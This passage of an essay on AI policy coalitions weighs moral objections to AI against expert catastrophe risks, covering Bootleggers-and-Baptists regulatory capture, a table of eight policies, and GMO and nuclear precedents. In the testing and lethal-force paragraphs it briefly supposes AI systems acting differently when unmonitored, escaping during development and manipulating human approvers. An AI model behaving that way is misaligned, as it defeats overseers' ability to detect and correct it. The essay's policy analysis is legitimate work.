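Skitka and colleagues also report that people with strong moral convictions will tolerate almost any means, including lying and violence, to achieve an end they consider morally right. A few opponents of AI have already used violence. jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* describes how two people shot at the door of Altman's home within days of an earlier attack there. It also describes how someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indiana councilman who had approved a data center, and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". These are isolated crimes, and nobody has shown that moral campaigning caused them.

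The best argument for accepting these drawbacks is that moral conviction gets people to act. Skitka and colleagues cite an analysis of 21 data sets with 39,085 cases, in which stronger conviction went with more voting and activism, equally on the left and the right. Most people support alignment policy, but few do anything about it. Moralized issues can also produce detailed policy, as smoking shows. Skitka and colleagues note that smoking went from a matter of taste to an increasingly moral one over the last 50 to 60 years. Over the same period, governments adopted warning labels, taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free workplaces through a series of compromises.

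### Objections as more than a means

In the arguments so far, moral objections are something alignment advocates might use. Other critics reject this premise and think that people who object to AI judges or AI companions deserve an answer, whatever anyone believes about superintelligence.

Their complaint is partly about who sets the agenda. *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, says that both industry-backed political camps use "safety" as marketing. It urges organizers to reject that language and campaign against the concentration of wealth and power in corporations. An AlgorithmWatch position paper objects that fear of extinction makes every other problem look small, and notes that the foundation Open Philanthropy has given $336 million to safety research focused on alignment.

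There is also a moral argument for this. A defendant who says that a machine should not sentence him is making a claim about how the state must treat him. If a campaign collects his signature and then drops his cause in exchange for an audit law, it has used him as a means to its own end, which is close to what he accused the state of doing. In a democracy, he also has the right to vote on what kind of society he lives in without first proving that the alternative would cause mass deaths.

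Alignment advocates can accept all of this and still say that each objection must be weighed against others. Some objections are unjust, as Nussbaum argued about disgust. More importantly, a catastrophe would also destroy what these critics want to protect. If the Delphi experts' estimates are even roughly right, a government that devoted all its effort to addressing objections to AI clergy and AI art would be neglecting the same people's lives. But this argument is about priorities, and it doesn't justify using the objections as a recruiting tool.

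### Bootleggers and Baptists

Some critics in and around the industry would disregard both the moral objections and the forecasts of catastrophe. Martin Casado, a general partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, made this case in the Fortune article *Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst* (2024). The strongest version of the argument is that regulators can't get the information they need from public disapproval or from experts' uncalibrated beliefs, so a law based on either could ban useful products and still miss the real dangers.

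These critics also warn about who would benefit. Fortune (2023) reports that Casado's colleague Marc Andreessen compared the campaign for AI regulation to Prohibition, when sincere Baptists and criminal bootleggers both wanted the government to ban alcohol. The idea comes from the economist Bruce Yandle, who took a government job reviewing proposed regulations in 1976 and found, to his surprise, that companies sometimes feared he would succeed in removing expensive rules. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this with laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on principle, and bootleggers because they remove the competition. Regulators are content too, because a simple rule is easy to enforce.

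Like Sunstein, Yandle explains how people with different reasons come to support the same law, but he is much less optimistic about the result. The Baptists make the law respectable, while the bootleggers care about its details, so the details tend to suit the bootleggers. For example, a safety test that cost every AI developer $10 million would take 0.02% of a year's revenue from a company with revenue of $50 billion, but half from a startup with revenue of $20 million. Sincere safety advocates might support the test without noticing that it had removed a competitor to the largest companies.

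The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks AI is especially prone to this. Leadership has shifted among five or six companies, with about ten others close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by roughly 80% since 2023. Such competition gives companies a motive to seek protection, and lawmakers depend on them for technical advice. R Street grants that many safety advocates are sincere. It would rely instead on private standards bodies, insurers and firms that certify AI systems, which would lose customers if their assurances proved worthless.

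R Street's comparison of such firms to credit-rating agencies is unfortunate. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid those agencies to rate the mortgage securities they were selling, and the agencies gave top ratings to securities that later collapsed. Insurers would offer little protection against a disaster large enough to bankrupt them. Waiting for evidence is also a poor rule for a harm that nobody could undo.

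Yandle's theory also doesn't fit the new safety laws very well. New York's applies only to very large developers, so it spares the startups that Andreessen says he wants to protect. By the same reasoning, investors who fund campaigns for lighter rules that they would profit from are bootleggers too, and sincere believers in free markets are their Baptists. The theory is still a useful warning about other proposals. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a paper by a former regulator, finds that the pattern appears under every administration while the winning moral arguments change. Someone who wants a law to protect an industry can choose whichever moral objection is popular at the time.

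### Eight policies

Whether a coalition makes sense depends on what it asks for. The next table shows which moral objection and which expert risk each of eight proposals addresses. The last column concerns loss of control, the danger that people can no longer correct or switch off an advanced AI system. Nobody has measured these effects, so the entries are judgments based on how each policy would work.

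| Policy | Moral objection | Expert risk | Effect on loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Companies experiment on the public, including children | Dangerous capabilities; weapons and cyberattacks | Real, if a regulator can block a release |
| Human control of lethal force | Machines should not decide who dies | Weapons and cyberattacks | Some |
| Liability | Nobody answers for the harm | Competitive dynamics; fraud | Some, mainly through smaller accidents |
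| Outside audits | Companies are dishonest | Governance failure; dangerous capabilities | Real, if auditors see internal systems |
| Limits on training runs | It is arrogant or blasphemous to build such machines | Dangerous capabilities; competitive dynamics | Potentially the largest |
| Bans on AI companions for minors | Machines should not replace human love and care | Overreliance | Almost none |
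| Bans on AI in certain professions | Some roles belong to humans | Loss of human agency; unemployment | Very little |
| Data center moratoria | Rich companies impose costs on communities | Environmental harm; power centralization | Uncertain |

Testing before release is the policy best suited to a coalition, because parents and alignment researchers both need inspectors who can examine a model and stop a company from releasing it. They need different tests, though. A week of conversations with simulated teenagers may show that a chatbot encourages self-harm, but it won't show whether the system behaves differently when it detects no monitoring, so the two groups would have to insist on both kinds of test. Testing before release also comes too late for some dangers, since a model can escape or do damage while its developer is still working on it, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

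Audits can cover that gap because auditors can inspect systems that a company uses only internally. But hardly anyone feels morally outraged by a missing audit, so a coalition would need another source of motivation. Audits can also be close to worthless if they only check whether a company followed a safety plan it wrote itself.

Liability has more popular appeal, because people feel that somebody should pay for harm. It makes developers more careful about harms whose victims can sue. It works badly for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns and no one could sue after human extinction. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a partial solution, in which courts would impose punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse.

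Requiring human control of lethal force is the one rule supported by both a strong dignity objection and a leading expert concern about AI risk. If a person must approve every strike, a malfunctioning or misaligned system loses its most direct way to kill people, though it could still attack computer networks or manipulate the people giving the approval. The rule also fails on both dignity and safety grounds if an officer approves hundreds of targets a day without examining them.

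Limits on training runs could stop companies from building systems they can't control, which is the source of the danger. They would work only if rival countries complied and the limit kept up with changes in technique, which is Leicht's worry. They also have the fewest natural supporters. Some religious objectors think it is wrong to build such machines at all, but most people object to what AI does, and a limit on training would leave every existing AI judge and AI companion in place.

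A ban on AI companions for minors has strong moral support but would do nothing about the other systems the same company is training. The ban might teach legislators to regulate AI companies and get the companies used to obeying, but politicians could equally point to it as proof that they have dealt with AI. It is still worth debating as a way to protect children.

Yandle's theory best fits bans on AI in law, therapy or teaching, because lawyers, therapists and teachers would gain from them. These bans would do little to prevent loss of control. If judges and civil servants stay human, a country keeps people who could do the work if it had to switch its AI systems off, but only a very broad set of bans would make much difference.

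Data center moratoria are the hardest to judge. According to Data Center Watch figures cited by Brookings, local opposition blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, roughly as many projects as in all of 2025. In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centers permanently (Spotlight PA, 2026). Less computing power might slow the race between developers, but a local ban can move a project to the next county. A national moratorium, such as the one in the bill Tran (2026) discusses, would be harder to avoid within the United States, though companies could build abroad, where American inspectors would have less access.

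The writer Andy Masley thinks the backlash is a good opportunity to invite more people to think seriously about AI, but doubts it will help safety on its own. Part of the problem is that many opponents would have no complaint left if a company generated its own electricity and recycled its water, yet its models would be just as dangerous.

The policies with the strongest moral appeal, apart from human control of weapons, therefore tend to do the least to prevent loss of control. A coalition that followed its members' feelings would end up with bans on AI companions and on AI in certain professions, so someone would have to steer it toward testing and audits.

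### Genetically modified food and nuclear technology

Moral opposition shaped two earlier technologies, and both times it was better at stopping things than at directing attention to the worst dangers.

Opponents of genetically modified crops largely won in Europe. The European Union (EU) approved no new ones between the late 1990s and 2004. Since 2015, member states have been able to ban the growing of crops that the EU has approved, and more than half have done so. European farmers now grow a single modified crop, an insect-resistant maize. But Europe still imports millions of tons of modified soy a year to feed its livestock, so the victory affected its food supply less than its farming.

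The law also came to treat crops differently depending on how they were made, which matters to someone who objects to unnatural food but is a poor guide to risk. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that crops made by precise gene editing fall under the strict rules. Crops bred by exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals remain exempt, because those methods are older and have a long safety record. European lawmakers have since moved to relax the rules for gene editing.

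Opposition to genetically modified crops harmed some people the opponents did not want to hurt. In 2000, scientists announced Golden Rice, which supplies vitamin A to children who lack it. The Philippines became the first country to approve it for commercial growing in 2021, but a court there revoked the permit in 2024. Early versions contained too little of the nutrient, so opponents were not the only cause of the delay. A 2011 industry survey put the average cost of bringing a modified crop to market at $136 million, about a quarter of it for meeting regulations. Large seed companies could afford that but most university laboratories could not, so activists who disliked Monsanto helped protect it from competition.

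Meanwhile, the danger that first worried scientists got less attention. Stix and Maas recount that biologists at the 1975 Asilomar conference set standards for recombinant DNA research partly because they feared creating new infectious diseases. The protests of the 1990s were about food, and experiments that make viruses more dangerous have never provoked a movement as large, although they are much closer to what experts would call a catastrophic risk.

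Nuclear weapons are a more hopeful example. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that moral revulsion is one reason no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. Fear of retaliation must also explain much of this, but if she is even partly right, a sacred value has reduced the risk of catastrophe. This supports the campaign for human control of lethal force, which is trying to create a similar taboo.

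The campaign against nuclear testing is closer to today's arguments about AI and children. In the late 1950s, researchers in St. Louis began collecting baby teeth to measure strontium-90, a radioactive substance that bomb tests had spread through the food supply. In 1962 the group SANE published an advertisement in which the pediatrician Benjamin Spock worried about the effect of testing on children. The next year the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere. The treaty protected children from fallout but allowed underground testing. American activism against the bomb faded soon afterward, as the historian Paul Boyer has described, and the world's stock of warheads roughly doubled by the mid-1980s.

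Opposition to nuclear power also had mixed results. In the United States, critics complained that one agency both promoted the industry and policed it, and in 1974 Congress created a separate regulator, with the kind of independence that alignment advocates want for AI oversight. But Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 while still burning coal. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in an early version of a study that the phase-out caused about 1,100 deaths a year, mostly through air pollution.

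### Whether it is honest to campaign on children's safety

Some people who campaign to protect children from chatbots are much more afraid of human extinction. Having a second motive is not enough to make their campaign dishonest, though they might still be misleading the parents who join them. SANE was open about wanting to end the arms race, and its advertisement did not deceive parents, because fallout did threaten children and a test ban did protect them. A parent who supports a ban on AI companions for minors likewise gets what the campaign promised, even if the organizers are more worried about extinction.

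It would be dishonest to promote a measure by claiming benefits it doesn't have. A limit on training runs would do very little for a teenager who is attached to an existing chatbot, so presenting it as child protection would deceive people. Using false statistics is also dishonest, even in a good cause. Masley, who thinks advanced AI is dangerous, refuses to go along with misconceptions about data centers for the sake of AI safety, and says that people in the field should not spread the bad statistics behind much of the backlash.

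A campaign that says nothing false but hides what it would give up is a harder case. Suppose a safety group recruits churches to support a bill that bans AI companions for minors and requires audits of large developers. Late in the negotiations, the industry offers to accept the audits if the ban is dropped. A group that cares mainly about extinction would be tempted to agree, and the churches would learn too late that their ally valued the audits more than the ban. So allies owe one another an account of their priorities more than a full account of their fears. Critch's rule of admitting that members mean different things would cover most of this if organizers also applied it to priorities.

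Secrecy would probably not work for long, since journalists have already traced the money behind several safety groups. Candor also matters for the policies that would do most to prevent loss of control. Someone who supports limits on training runs only to save jobs could reasonably stop supporting them once a company offered generous compensation. Only people who understand the danger of losing control would then have a reason to keep the limits.
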